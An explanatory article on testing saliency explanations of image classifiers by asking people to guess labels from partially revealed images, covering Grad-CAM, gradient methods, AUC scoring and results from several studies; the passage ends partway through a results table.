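# Testing explanations by asking people to guess the label: ranked image regions and ranked words

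## What the test measures and what it needs

In a label-guessing test, a person sees a small part of an input and tries to guess the label for the whole input. For example, the screen might show 5% of the pixels in a photograph of a cat and leave the rest blank, and the person chooses between "cat", a few wrong labels and "I don't know". A computer procedure selects the visible pixels by working out which 5% mattered most to an image-recognition program that had processed the same photograph. If the person answers "cat", that counts in the procedure's favour. Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues (2021) built this test for images in *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*, and Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) adapted it to text in *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, where people see a few words instead of pixels.

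Explanation procedures exist because even the engineers who train modern image-recognition programs cannot easily tell how the programs reach their answers. Many such procedures are available, and they often disagree about the same input, so researchers want a way to tell which ones a person can use.

### From a classifier to a masked picture

The program in question is a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. For an image $x$, it computes a score $S_c(x)$ for every category $c$ and outputs the category with the highest score, called the predicted label. The category recorded in the dataset is called the true label, and it can differ from the predicted label. Most image classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which pass the image through many layers, each detecting patterns in the previous layer's output. Training on labelled examples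 sets the network's millions of internal numbers, so the network contains no written rule for "cat" that someone could look up.

A saliency method scores each part of an input by how much it contributes to the classifier's output. The scores for one input form its saliency map, usually shown as a heatmap that is brighter where the scores are higher. The label-guessing test uses only the order of the scores. It ranks the pixels from highest to lowest, keeps the top few per cent visible and hides the rest. The pattern of visible and hidden pixels is called a mask, and the share left visible is the exposure rate. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for these networks, has 50,176 pixels, so an exposure rate of 5% leaves about 2,500 visible. Raising the rate to 10% adds about 2,500 more, the next in the ranking, and keeps the first ones visible.

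The experiment also needs a random baseline, which orders the pixels by chance and is shown to people in exactly the same way as the real rankings. A score means little without it, because people can sometimes guess the label without a good ranking. Someone choosing at random among five labels will be right a fifth of the time, and pixels scattered across a photograph may already reveal a colour or an outline. A method should be judged by how far it beats the random ranking on the same pictures.

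The experimenter needs a trained classifier, inputs with true labels, one or more saliency methods, the random baseline, and people who have not seen the full pictures. The classifier is not used again after the saliency maps are made. People look at pieces of the original photograph without being told the classifier's answer. The test measures how early in a ranking a person has seen enough to recognise the true label.

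### How the saliency methods score the parts

The simplest method is the vanilla gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, ranked pixels by how much a tiny change in each would move the score of a category, which is the derivative

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}.$$

Each pixel's score is the size of the derivative of the classifier's output with respect to that pixel. A single backward pass through the network (backpropagation, which is also used in training) computes the derivatives for every pixel. If the classifier were a weighted sum of pixel values, the derivatives would be the weights. For a deep network, they are the weights of the best linear approximation around that one photograph.

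Maps made this way look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivative jumps about between pictures that a person could not tell apart, and their remedy was to average the maps of many slightly noisy copies:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

SmoothGrad produced good pictures with noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and using more than 50 noisy copies made little difference. It can also be added to other gradient methods, so the survey *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) treats it as an extension rather than a separate method.

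Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass. Many networks consist largely of units that pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the returning signal at units that output zero in the forward pass. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) also blocked the signal wherever it was negative, which removes whatever would have lowered the activation under study. The maps show crisp edges, but for a photograph of a cat and a dog, the "cat" and "dog" maps are nearly the same.

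That last complaint comes from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, who worked at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. By that depth the network has boiled the photograph down to a set of coarse grids, or feature maps, $A^k$, each responding to some pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the category's score with respect to it, adds the grids up and discards negative totals:

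$$L_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

The result then has to be stretched to the size of the photograph. For ResNets the grid is only 7 by 7, so 5% of the picture is about two and a half cells. The visible pixels therefore form patches, whereas a gradient method would scatter them.

Integrated Gradients addresses a different fault of the plain gradient, which can be close to zero even for features that mattered a good deal. For example, if the cat's ears have already raised the "cat" score as far as they can, a tiny change to them barely affects the score. The method therefore adds up the gradients along a straight path from a reference input, such as an all-black picture, to the real input.

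LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no gradients, so it works for any classifier, including non-differentiable ones. It makes altered versions of the input, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a simple model, such as a linear one, to those results. The simple model's weights become the scores.

Attention weights are used for text. Layers in language models such as BERT compute how much each word should draw on every other word, and averaging these weights over all the layers, or over the last layer alone, gives each word a score. The calculation doesn't involve a category, so the ranking is the same whether one wants to explain why the model called a film review positive or why it did not call it negative. With gradients or LIME, the ranking depends on which of these is being explained.

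### The game behind the test

The test descends from an online game that von Ahn, Liu and Blum described in *Peekaboom* (2006). Computer-vision researchers then badly lacked data on where objects are in pictures, and the game got people to mark the objects by making it fun. The server paired two strangers. One, called Boom, saw a picture and a related word; the other, Peek, saw a blank screen. Each click by Boom showed Peek a circle of the picture with a radius of 20 pixels. Peek typed guesses, which Boom could mark as hot or cold. When Peek guessed the word, both players got the same points and swapped roles.

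Boom did best by uncovering only what Peek needed. If the picture showed a car and a dog and the word was "dog", Boom would uncover the dog. The order of the clicks was also informative. Von Ahn and colleagues report that Boom typically uncovered the most telling part first, such as the dog's face before its legs. In the first month, August 2005, 14,153 players completed more than 1.1 million successful rounds.

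A sequence of clicks ranks image regions, as a saliency map does, so Lu and colleagues replaced Boom with a saliency method and kept a person as Peek. The test differs from the game in three other ways. A human Boom can adjust to Peek's guesses, send hints or point at a spot, whereas a saliency method's ranking is fixed before anyone sees it. Peek typed any word that came to mind, but the person in the test picks from a list. Finally, Boom was trying to convey a word, while a saliency method is meant to score how much each region influenced the classifier. A ranking can do this well and still be of little help to a viewer.

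### Guessing compared with choosing, predicting and rating

Several other ways of testing explanations on people already existed. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives three examples of experiments that need only lay people and a simplified task. In a binary forced choice, the person sees two heatmaps of the cat photograph and picks the better one. In forward simulation, the person sees the photograph with an explanation and predicts the classifier's label, whether or not that label is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person is also told that the classifier's label was "cat", and has to say what would need to change for the label to be "dog".

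Lu and colleagues consider their test similar to none of these. I think most readers would find it closest to forward simulation, since people give a label in both, but the scoring differs. Suppose the classifier mistakes a cat for a fox. A person who says "cat" is right in a label-guessing test but wrong in forward simulation, where the goal is to predict the classifier's answer. The tests also differ in how much of the image people see. In forward simulation, someone who sees the whole photograph can name the animal and ignore the explanation, and if the classifier is accurate, that will usually be a correct prediction. In the label-guessing test, with 95% of the picture hidden, people can use only the pixels that the saliency method selected.

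Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend that tests in real applications compare the explanations with ones people have produced. Boom's clicks would be a natural choice here, since they give a human ranking that could mark the top of the scale, with the random baseline near the bottom. The 2021 image study used only the random baseline.

Guessing a label leaves less room for opinion than rating a heatmap, mainly because a guess can be checked against the true label. When two people disagree about which of two heatmaps is better, there is no such record to settle it. An experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues shows that a more attractive visualisation can be less useful. They took photographs containing two kinds of object, made a visualisation for each kind, and asked 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, which of the two it depicted. The classifiers were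 VGG-16 and AlexNet, standard networks of the time. The researchers thought the Guided Backpropagation pictures more pleasing than those of Deconvolution, an older related method. Yet workers named the right object in 53% of cases with Deconvolution and 44% with Guided Backpropagation, which is below the 50% expected from chance. Combining Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM raised its score to 61%.

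A heatmap's appearance also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the classifier. Smilkov and colleagues found that the way scores are converted into colours strongly affects the impression a map makes. A few extreme pixels can turn nearly all the rest black unless their values are capped, and multiplying the map by the photograph makes it look sharper, perhaps only because the photograph was sharp. The colour scale doesn't affect a test that uses only the order of the pixels, but some of the other choices they list do. For instance, a pixel with a strongly negative gradient ranks near the top if such gradients count as important and at the very bottom otherwise, so an experimenter has to fix this rule before the first trial and report it.

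Participants must still judge when a patch of fur is enough to answer "cat" and when to press "I don't know". They also can't recognise an animal they have never seen. People differ in both judgement and knowledge, but these differences affect every saliency method in the experiment, and assigning pictures and methods to people at random keeps the differences from systematically favouring one method.

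### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the classifier used. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search. Its accuracy on new pictures was 82%, lower than its results on the search images had led them to expect. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The classifier had learned to use gender, which worked on the training pictures because 78% of the doctors in them were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training pictures, keeping the number of pictures the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose to 90%. This improvement is decent evidence that the maps had correctly shown what the classifier used.

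Plausibility is how convincing or sensible an explanation is to people. If a map highlights the wings and fuselage in a photograph of an airplane against the sky, hardly anyone would object to it. But airplanes in photographs usually have sky behind them, and a classifier can do well by relying on the sky, as Lu and colleagues point out. If the classifier being explained did that, the map is plausible but unfaithful, and a map that highlighted the sky would be faithful, though most people would think it was a mistake. If the classifier relied on the wings, the first map is both plausible and faithful. Someone has to examine the classifier to tell which case is true, because the map would look the same in both.

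## Running the test on images

In the 2021 study, Lu and colleagues used four saliency methods to explain a pretrained ResNet50 classifier, a 50-layer convolutional network that researchers had used widely since 2016. The methods were vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM, and the baseline was a random ordering of the pixels. The results therefore concern one network and methods that were already four to eight years old.

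### Choosing the photographs

Lu and colleagues used two sets of photographs. They drew ten pictures at random from each of the 30 most common classes in Food101, a collection of pictures of dishes sorted by name. They built the other set, Animal95, from OpenImages, a large public collection in which boxes mark where the objects are. They used the boxes to extract the object areas and kept the 95 most frequent animals, with ten pictures of each.

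Each picture in Animal95 shows only one kind of animal, though it may show several animals of that kind, or other objects such as a sofa. If a picture showed both a dog and a cat, a person might answer "dog" when the dataset's label was "cat", and that mistake would not be evidence about the ranking.

This gave 300 food pictures and 950 animal pictures. Each picture had five rankings, which made 1,500 combinations of picture and ranking for food and 4,750 for animals. For each combination, the researchers made seven masked copies, showing the top 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 75% of the pixels. The steps are smaller at the low end, where a good ranking should have an advantage over a poor one.

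### One trial from start to finish

Suppose a worker gets the cat photograph with the Grad-CAM ranking. The screen shows the top 5% of the pixels and a list of answers: the correct label, several wrong ones drawn at random, and "I don't know". If the worker picks "cat", the trial ends and a new photograph appears. If the worker picks a wrong label or "I don't know", the program uncovers more pixels, up to the top 10%, and shows the list again. This continues until the worker picks "cat", or picks "I don't know" with the whole photograph in view. The program records the exposure rate at which the worker got the label right.

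Each combination of picture and ranking went through ten trials, which makes 62,500 in all, and workers received their combinations at random.

The test uses the same idea as Peekaboom, where von Ahn and colleagues assumed that the area Boom had uncovered when Peek typed the right word was exactly enough to guess it. That was a fairly close estimate because Boom uncovered the picture in small circles. The last steps in the test are larger, so if someone could have recognised the cat at 31%, the program records 50%, because that is the next mask they see. Every ranking goes through the same steps, so this doesn't favour any of them in advance, but it makes it harder to tell apart rankings where people need to see a lot of the picture before they can guess.

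The two procedures also differ when a person is stuck. In Peekaboom, players could pass, which ended the picture without points. In the test, a single click on "I don't know" reveals more of the picture. Lu and colleagues paid a fixed sum for a batch of pictures, so a worker gained nothing by answering early. A cautious person may half recognise the cat at 10%, press "I don't know" twice to be sure, and answer at 20%. An impatient one may click on labels until one works. The recorded exposure rate depends on these habits as well as on the ranking, so it makes sense to compare methods within one experiment, but comparing scores from different crowds is risky.

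### From answers to a curve and one number

The accuracy-exposure curve plots the share of correct answers at each exposure rate, averaged over all the trials for one saliency method on one dataset. A good method's curve climbs early. To compare methods by a single number, Lu and colleagues calculate the area under the curve, or AUC. Let the exposure rates be $r_1 = 0 < r_2 < \dots < r_n = 1$, and let $a_i$ be a method's accuracy at rate $r_i$. Then

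$$\mathrm{AUC} = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \frac{a_i + a_{i+1}}{2}\,(r_{i+1} - r_i).$$

Each term is the area of a trapezoid, which is the width of one step in exposure times the average of the accuracies at the step's two ends.

In this example with invented numbers, ten people see a picture with ranking A and ten others see it with ranking B. To keep the arithmetic short, we use only four masks and assume that accuracy at zero exposure is 0.

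| Exposure rate | 0% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with A (invented) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy with B (invented) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For A, the four trapezoids are

$$0.05 \times 0.2 + 0.15 \times 0.55 + 0.30 \times 0.75 + 0.50 \times 0.9 = 0.7675.$$

For B, they are

$$0.05 \times 0.05 + 0.15 \times 0.35 + 0.30 \times 0.8 + 0.50 \times 1.0 = 0.795.$$

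B has the higher AUC, although four times as many people recognised the picture from A's top 5%, because each trapezoid is weighted by its width. The step from 50% to 100% covers half of the horizontal axis, so two people who are slow to recognise the picture with A lower its AUC by more than its good start raised it. Similarly, on the 2021 study's grid, exposure rates up to 30% can contribute at most 0.275 to the AUC, while those above 50% can contribute 0.5. Experimenters who care about very short explanations should therefore look at the accuracy at 5% or 10% directly, and publish the whole curve along with the AUC.

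An AUC of 1 is out of reach on this grid. The smallest mask shows 5% of the pixels, so the best possible result is that everyone answers correctly at 5%. The curve then rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over the first step and stays at 1, which gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.05 \times (0 + 1) + 0.95 \times 1 = 0.975.$$

This calculation again takes the accuracy at zero exposure as 0. Lu and colleagues do not report a value for it, and their workers never had to label a blank picture. Using 0.2 instead, the chance accuracy with five labels, would add 0.005 to the first trapezoid for every method. The ceiling would then be 0.98, and the order of the methods would not change.

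### Who still counts after a right answer

A trial stops at the first right answer, so a person who recognises the cat at 10% never answers at 15%. The experimenter has to decide whether to count that person in the accuracy at 15%. Suppose six of ten people get the label right at 5%, and one of the remaining four gets it right at 10%. If the first six still count as correct, the accuracy at 10% is 70%. If only the four people still guessing count, it is 25%, and the curve falls from 60% even though nobody has become worse at recognising the picture.

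Lu and colleagues do not say which rule they used, but the natural choice is to count people as correct from their first right answer onwards, since the program records only the exposure rate of that answer. This rule assumes that someone who can name a picture from a few pixels can also name it from more. In their later study of text, Lu and colleagues say that this almost always holds for images, but give two exceptions. A picture may be ambiguous, if it contains both a cat and a dog, for instance. More rarely, the visible pixels may trace an object, such as the outline of a cat's head against a grey sky, and more pixels could then hide the outline. The assumption is reasonable for Animal95, which has no pictures with two kinds of animal. But the procedure cannot test it, because people see no more of a picture once they have named it. A lucky guess also ends the trial, so the procedure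 cannot distinguish it from recognition.

Under this rule the AUC has a simple meaning. A person who first gets the label right at rate $r_i$ adds nothing to the curve up to $r_{i-1}$ and counts in full from $r_i$ on, with a straight line in between. That person's own area is

$$1 - \frac{r_{i-1} + r_i}{2},$$

and a method's AUC is the average of these areas over all trials. It equals one minus the average exposure that people needed, if each person's need is placed halfway between the last failure and the first success. In the invented example, people needed 23.25% of the picture on average with A and 20.5% with B, and subtracting these from 1 gives the two AUCs above. A person who needs the whole photograph still adds 0.125 on the 2021 grid, because the step before it is 75%. A person who fails even then adds nothing.

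### Results for food and animals

Grad-CAM came first on both datasets and the random baseline came last. Each lead in the table is a method's AUC minus the random baseline's AUC, calculated from the values Lu and colleagues report.

| Ranking | Food101 AUC | Lead over random | Animal95 AUC | Lead over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.639 | 0.305 | 0.752 | 0.398 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.469 | 0.135 | 0.696 | 0.342 |
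| SmoothGrad | 0.425 | 0.091 | 0.592 | 0.238 |
| Vanilla gradient | 0.396 | 0.062 | 0.608 | 0.254 |
| Random baseline | 0.334 | – | 0.354 | – |

If people counted as correct from their first right answer, they needed on average about 36% of a food picture with Grad-CAM and 67% with the random baseline. For animals, the figures are 25% and 65%. The baseline figures look high. A photograph missing a random half of its pixels is usually grainy but still recognisable, so one would expect most people to have answered by then. Perhaps many workers held back because there was no penalty for waiting, or perhaps the researchers calculated the curves by another rule. Either way, these percentages are less certain than the ranking of the methods.

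Lu and colleagues think the animal scores are higher because animals are easier to recognise than dishes. They suspect that culture also matters, since a worker may not know a dish from another country, and the workers did differ from one another more on food than on animals. But if animals were simply easier, people should also have recognised them sooner from randomly chosen pixels. The random baseline rose by only 0.02 from food to animals, while the scores for the four saliency methods rose by between 0.11 and 0.23. Animals therefore seem to be easier to recognise mainly when the pixels are well chosen. An animal often has one small distinctive part, such as its face, and a ranking can put that part at the top. A curry looks much the same all over the plate, so choosing which pixels to show first helps less.

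Guided Backpropagation did much better here than in the experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues, where workers had to tell apart its maps for two objects in the same picture. The method's maps for different categories look alike, but this does no harm in Animal95 because each picture has one kind of animal. A map that picks out the animal helps the viewer whichever category it was meant to explain. A high score in this test therefore doesn't indicate that a method can separate evidence for one category from evidence for another.

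SmoothGrad was ahead of the vanilla gradient by 0.029 AUC on food but behind it by 0.016 on animals. It is unclear from these numbers whether SmoothGrad's cleaner maps help people guess. Lu and colleagues give no error bars for the AUCs, so the reversal could reflect a real difference between food and animals or just the particular pictures and workers. When they recalculated the scores with fewer workers per picture, Grad-CAM always came first and Guided Backpropagation second.

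The same paper also scored the rankings automatically, using a classifier instead of people. None of the four automatic scores put the methods in the same order as the crowd did.

### Why Grad-CAM came first

Lu and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's lead to its coarse grid. Enlarging the grid to the size of the photograph fills in the values between cells smoothly, so neighbouring pixels have similar scores and the top-ranked ones form connected areas. The top pixels of the other three methods are scattered.

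They call the result rather counter-intuitive, because Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad trace the outlines of objects more accurately. Anyone comparing the heatmaps would probably have picked one of those two. But people in the test see only pieces of the photograph, and a thin line of pixels along the edge of an ear shows little of the fur on either side, while a patch of the same area may contain an eye and part of the nose.

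This explanation is plausible, but the experiment could not test it, because Grad-CAM differs from the other methods both in where it places the visible pixels and in how it groups them. Morrison, Jain and colleagues (2023) built their own guessing game around explanations of the classifier GoogLeNet. In *Eye into AI*, they criticise the 2021 study for using one random baseline for all the methods instead of a separate one for each. Grad-CAM's baseline would show patches of the usual size and smoothness in random places. If people guessed nearly as well from those, Grad-CAM's lead would come mostly from showing patches rather than from where it places them.

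A more recent experiment gives a partial answer. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) asked 43 people to name the object in masked photographs from ImageNet, a large collection used to train and test classifiers. They compared Grad-CAM with their own method, MorphoSHAP, which scores whole shapes in the picture, and with ShapBPT and PartitionSHAP, which also score regions. Since all four methods work with areas larger than a pixel, Grad-CAM had much less of an advantage from connected patches. It still came first, with 91.7% correct answers, followed by MorphoSHAP with 89.7%, ShapBPT with 85.6% and PartitionSHAP with 81.6%.

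The top two methods are only two percentage points apart, or about five answers if the 976 trials were spread evenly over the four methods. The paper's statistical test supports a difference somewhere among the four, but it doesn't show that any one of them is best. Grad-CAM's lead over PartitionSHAP is harder to attribute to chance, and it suggests that the location of the patches matters as well as the use of patches. But the experiment had no random baseline and included none of the three methods that Grad-CAM had beaten in 2021, so it does not repeat the earlier comparison.

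The participants in 2026 also chose the heatmap they found clearest and most accurate. They chose MorphoSHAP's 60.1% of the time and Grad-CAM's 15.2% of the time, although people had guessed the label slightly better with Grad-CAM.

### What the 2021 paper leaves open

Anyone repeating the experiment would have to make several decisions that the paper doesn't cover. Lu and colleagues put a demonstration of their interface online, which may settle some of them.

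They mention "several" wrong labels without giving a number. Going from four wrong labels to nine would halve the success rate of blind guessing, so the number affects every point on the curve. They also don't say whether the wrong labels stay the same after a mistake. If they do, a person can find the answer by elimination. Prabhakaran and colleagues specify that their participants chose among four classes and "Not sure". They used only one mask per picture, so nobody got a second guess, and they made the visible area equal for all four methods. This design gives one accuracy for each method instead of a curve, so there is no AUC.

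A larger gap concerns the classifier. Lu and colleagues call ResNet50 "pre-trained" but don't say on which categories, how often it labelled these photographs correctly, or whether they left out the ones it got wrong. Nor do they say whether the saliency maps explain the predicted label or the true one. When the classifier is right, the two labels are the same and the choice doesn't matter. But if it mistakes a cat for a fox, a map for "fox" may rank the pointed ears highest, while a map for "cat" may rank the whiskers highest. The viewer has to answer "cat" in both cases, so a method could score lower for showing accurately why the classifier was wrong. In the text study, Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by testing correctly classified and misclassified texts separately.

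The paper also omits rules needed for the ranking. A colour pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, and therefore has three gradients, which the experimenter must combine into one score. Lu and colleagues don't say how they combined them or how they treated negative gradients. Neither choice affects the random baseline, but both could raise or lower the results for the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad, which were already close. The colour used to fill the hidden part of the picture could also affect the results, because a black cat on a black screen loses its outline.

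A worker might also have seen the same photograph more than once. Each worker judged 20 combinations, and each photograph appeared in five combinations overall, one for each ranking. Lu and colleagues say that they drew the combinations at random, and they mention no rule against repeats. For food, which had 1,500 combinations, a random draw would show about two in five workers at least one repeated photograph. For animals, it would be about one in seven. A person who has just seen the whole cat will recognise it from almost any 5% of its pixels. Because the draw was random, repeats would not systematically favour any method, but they would make the differences between the methods look smaller than they are. In the text study, Lu and colleagues let each worker see a given text only once.

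## Choosing what to show and which wrong answers to offer

A saliency map ranks the pixels of a photograph, but the experimenter still has to turn that ranking into a test. They choose whether the visible pieces are large or small, and connected or scattered. They also choose whether to show a fixed share of the picture or uncover more after each failed guess, and which wrong labels to offer. These choices affect how many people recognise a picture, and they can affect which saliency method performs best.

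### The size and shape of the pieces

A small change to a fragment can determine whether people recognise it. In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) looked for the smallest pieces of photographs that people can still name. Weizmann USA's *Advancing Technology* describes how thousands of Mechanical Turk workers tried to identify pieces that the researchers had progressively cropped or reduced in resolution. A piece counts as minimal if people can name it but can't name any of its five slightly reduced versions. In Ullman's slides, *Minimal Images Class*, the share of people who recognised a piece falls from 93% to 3% in one example and from 79% to zero in another.

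In a label-guessing test, the edge of a mask may fall on either side of such a detail, so two rankings can uncover nearly the same 5% of a cat and get very different scores. These examples are extreme, though, because the search stops exactly where recognition collapses. According to *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Ullman and colleagues also measured the drop to the worst of the reduced versions. Ullman counts about 17 minimal pieces per class on average, so a ranking that misses one may still uncover another. Lucky and unlucky cuts should largely cancel out over several hundred pictures, but they may not over 20.

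The same exposure rate can also reveal very different amounts of detail. A 5% exposure rate shows about 2,500 pixels of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, but about 52,000 of a 1,024 by 1,024 one. Experimenters should therefore report the size of the photographs along with the exposure rate.

### Four kinds of fragment

Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, used the larger size. They took 60 photographs from Places365, a collection of scenes sorted into 365 categories, and blacked out all but 5% of each. Twenty showed objects (lighthouses or windmills), 20 indoor scenes (offices or dining rooms), and 20 landscapes (deserts or wheat fields).

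Each photograph yielded four fragments. Two came from applying the saliency methods Grad-CAM and XRAI to ResNet-152, a deeper version of the network in the 2021 study. XRAI computes an Integrated Gradients score for each pixel, divides the photograph into regions, and ranks the regions by the scores inside them. Both methods tend to uncover connected areas.

The other two fragments were based on data from 25 people in an earlier experiment. An eye tracker had recorded where they looked while they classified the full photographs, and they had also outlined the area they thought most relevant. For each measure, the researchers added up the results from all 25 people and kept the top 5% of the picture.

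In the main experiments, a participant saw a word such as "desert" for one second, then a fragment, and pressed one of two keys to say whether they matched. They matched in half of the trials, so guessing would produce errors 50% of the time. Each experiment had 24 participants, and the experiments differed only in which wrong labels they used. In Experiment 1, a mismatching word could be any of the other five categories. In Experiment 2, it was always the one similar to the correct category, so a fragment of a lighthouse came with either "lighthouse" or "windmill". Afterwards, 32 people saw each fragment next to its correct label and rated from 1 to 10 how well it depicted the category.

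| Photographs | Fragment from | Errors, Exp. 1 | Errors, Exp. 2 | Response time, Exp. 1 | Response time, Exp. 2 | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Gaze | 3.1% | 4.0% | 881 ms | 900 ms | 9.4 |
| | Drawing | 4.2% | 4.2% | 850 ms | 828 ms | 9.7 |
| | Grad-CAM | 11.9% | 15.0% | 980 ms | 1,059 ms | 6.7 |
| | XRAI | 9.2% | 7.5% | 962 ms | 947 ms | 8.6 |
| Indoor scenes | Gaze | 4.9% | 6.2% | 980 ms | 1,026 ms | 7.0 |
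| | Drawing | 4.9% | 9.0% | 985 ms | 995 ms | 6.8 |
| | Grad-CAM | 5.4% | 6.0% | 938 ms | 976 ms | 7.2 |
| | XRAI | 12.5% | 16.2% | 1,210 ms | 1,292 ms | 4.5 |
| Landscapes | Gaze | 10.0% | 12.9% | 1,006 ms | 1,014 ms | 7.2 |
| | Drawing | 12.1% | 10.4% | 974 ms | 947 ms | 7.0 |
| | Grad-CAM | 11.3% | 15.0% | 987 ms | 1,002 ms | 7.0 |
| | XRAI | 17.9% | 19.4% | 1,141 ms | 1,088 ms | 5.7 |

Neither saliency method was better for every kind of image. In Experiment 2, people made twice as many errors on objects with Grad-CAM as with XRAI (about 72 versus 36, out of 480 answers each). On indoor scenes, XRAI did much worse than Grad-CAM, which did as well as the fragments that came from people. XRAI also had the most errors on landscapes, although in Experiment 2 its difference from Grad-CAM there could have been due to chance.

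Müller and colleagues looked through the fragments for reasons for the errors. Grad-CAM had often uncovered the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill with some of its surroundings and left the more informative top hidden. XRAI tended to uncover areas with clear edges, such as the seat of a chair, a window or a computer monitor. With so little around it, a monitor looked like a dark square. In dining rooms, Grad-CAM tended to uncover the dishes on the table. These explanations were made after the fact, but they fit the errors well.

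Lu and colleagues attributed Grad-CAM's first place in the 2021 study to its connected regions. XRAI also produces connected regions, but its errors indoors show that a connected region can still be the wrong one. The gaze fragments suggest that the visible area doesn't have to be in one piece, because they were often separate blobs spread over the picture, yet people classified them about as well as the more compact drawings. Each blob was large enough to show part of an object, whereas a plain gradient method scatters single pixels. The size of the pieces may therefore matter more to people than whether they are connected.

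It is uncertain how far the results for objects apply to other objects. Lighthouses and windmills are both tall and have their most informative part at the top, so a method that tends to miss the top fails on both. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that Grad-CAM might have done better on objects whose parts are all equally informative. The participants also saw every photograph four times, once with each kind of fragment. The researchers used all 24 orders of the four kinds, so no kind always came last. But practice may have helped more with lighthouses, whose four fragments looked much alike, than with offices.

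The ratings followed the errors closely. Müller's participants rated pieces of photograph, and asking how well a piece depicts an office is close to asking whether one could recognise an office from it. In the 2026 experiment by Prabhakaran and colleagues, participants judged heatmaps instead, and they preferred ones that had not helped them guess best.

The researchers also gave the fragments to the ResNet-152 itself. It had to choose among all 365 categories, while people answered about a single word, so its scores can be compared across the four kinds of fragment but not with people's answers. The table gives the share of photographs for which the right category was among the network's top five guesses.

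| Fragment from | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 35% | 0% | 5% |
| Drawing | 80% | 0% | 15% |
| Grad-CAM | 30% | 0% | 15% |
| XRAI | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Müller and colleagues conclude that the two saliency methods compared largely the same way for people and the network, with XRAI better for objects and Grad-CAM better for landscapes. The evidence for this is weak. Out of 20 photographs per cell, XRAI led by ten objects to six, and Grad-CAM led by three landscapes to none. The difference between drawings and gaze is easier to believe. The network recognised 16 of the 20 objects from the drawings but only seven from the gaze fragments, while people did well with both. Müller and colleagues suspect that the network handled the blobs and their sharp edges badly. If so, a classifier is a poor substitute for people when the fragments vary in shape.

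The colour that covers the hidden part also matters, though perhaps not much. King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, laid horizontal bars over the objects in 80 photographs. The bars were black, the colour of the object, or the colour of the scene behind it. The 165 participants saw a photograph for 150 milliseconds, then a second one without bars, and said whether both showed the same class of object. They were right in 87.4% of cases with black bars, 87.1% with object-coloured bars and 85.5% with scene-coloured bars, compared with 93.0% without bars.

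Black looks like a reasonable choice for human viewers, although only the difference of about two points between black and scene-coloured bars was statistically significant, and the bars weren't placed according to a saliency map. The older convolutional networks in the same experiment did worst with neutral-coloured bars, so an experimenter who shows the same masked pictures to people and to a classifier can't assume that one colour is equally fair to both.

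### One fixed share or gradual uncovering

Müller and colleagues used one mask per fragment. They kept it at 5% partly because larger masks can make human and machine fragments look too similar, and partly because there was too little human data to fill a larger mask. For many photographs of objects, the 25 people had looked at or outlined only a small area. At 10%, only five of the 20 object photographs had enough gaze data to fill the mask, and only 12 had large enough drawings.

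Using a single mask size is simple, but the methods may rank differently at another size. When Müller and colleagues gave the network larger and larger fragments of the indoor scenes, XRAI overtook all the other kinds at about 25% of the picture. Above 30%, the right category was among the network's five best guesses for about nine in ten of the XRAI fragments. At 5%, though, people had done worst with XRAI. Nobody showed people the larger fragments, so we don't know whether the order would have changed for them too. For objects, the network did worse with drawings and XRAI as the fragments grew, because the added parts mostly lay outside the object, such as a lighthouse or windmill.

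Gradual uncovering avoids having to choose one size. *Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2019) used it to compare people's rankings of image regions with machines' rankings. The researchers divided 300 ImageNet photographs, six from each of 50 classes, into 50 small regions each, following the visible boundaries. For each photograph, five workers who knew the label clicked on the regions that helped them identify the object, starting with the most important. The researchers then merged the five orders into one.

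Three more orderings of the regions came from SHAP, a saliency method that divides credit for a classifier's output among the parts of the input. The classifiers were VGG19, Inception-V3 and Inception-ResNet-V2, well-known networks from 2014 to 2016 that had all labelled every photograph correctly. Other workers then saw one region at a time and typed up to three guesses after each. After 25 regions, they saw the whole photograph.

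| Order of regions from | Average regions needed, easy photographs | Average regions needed, difficult photographs | Recognised within 5 regions | Recognised in all, of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 8.7 | 14.3 | 62 | 222 |
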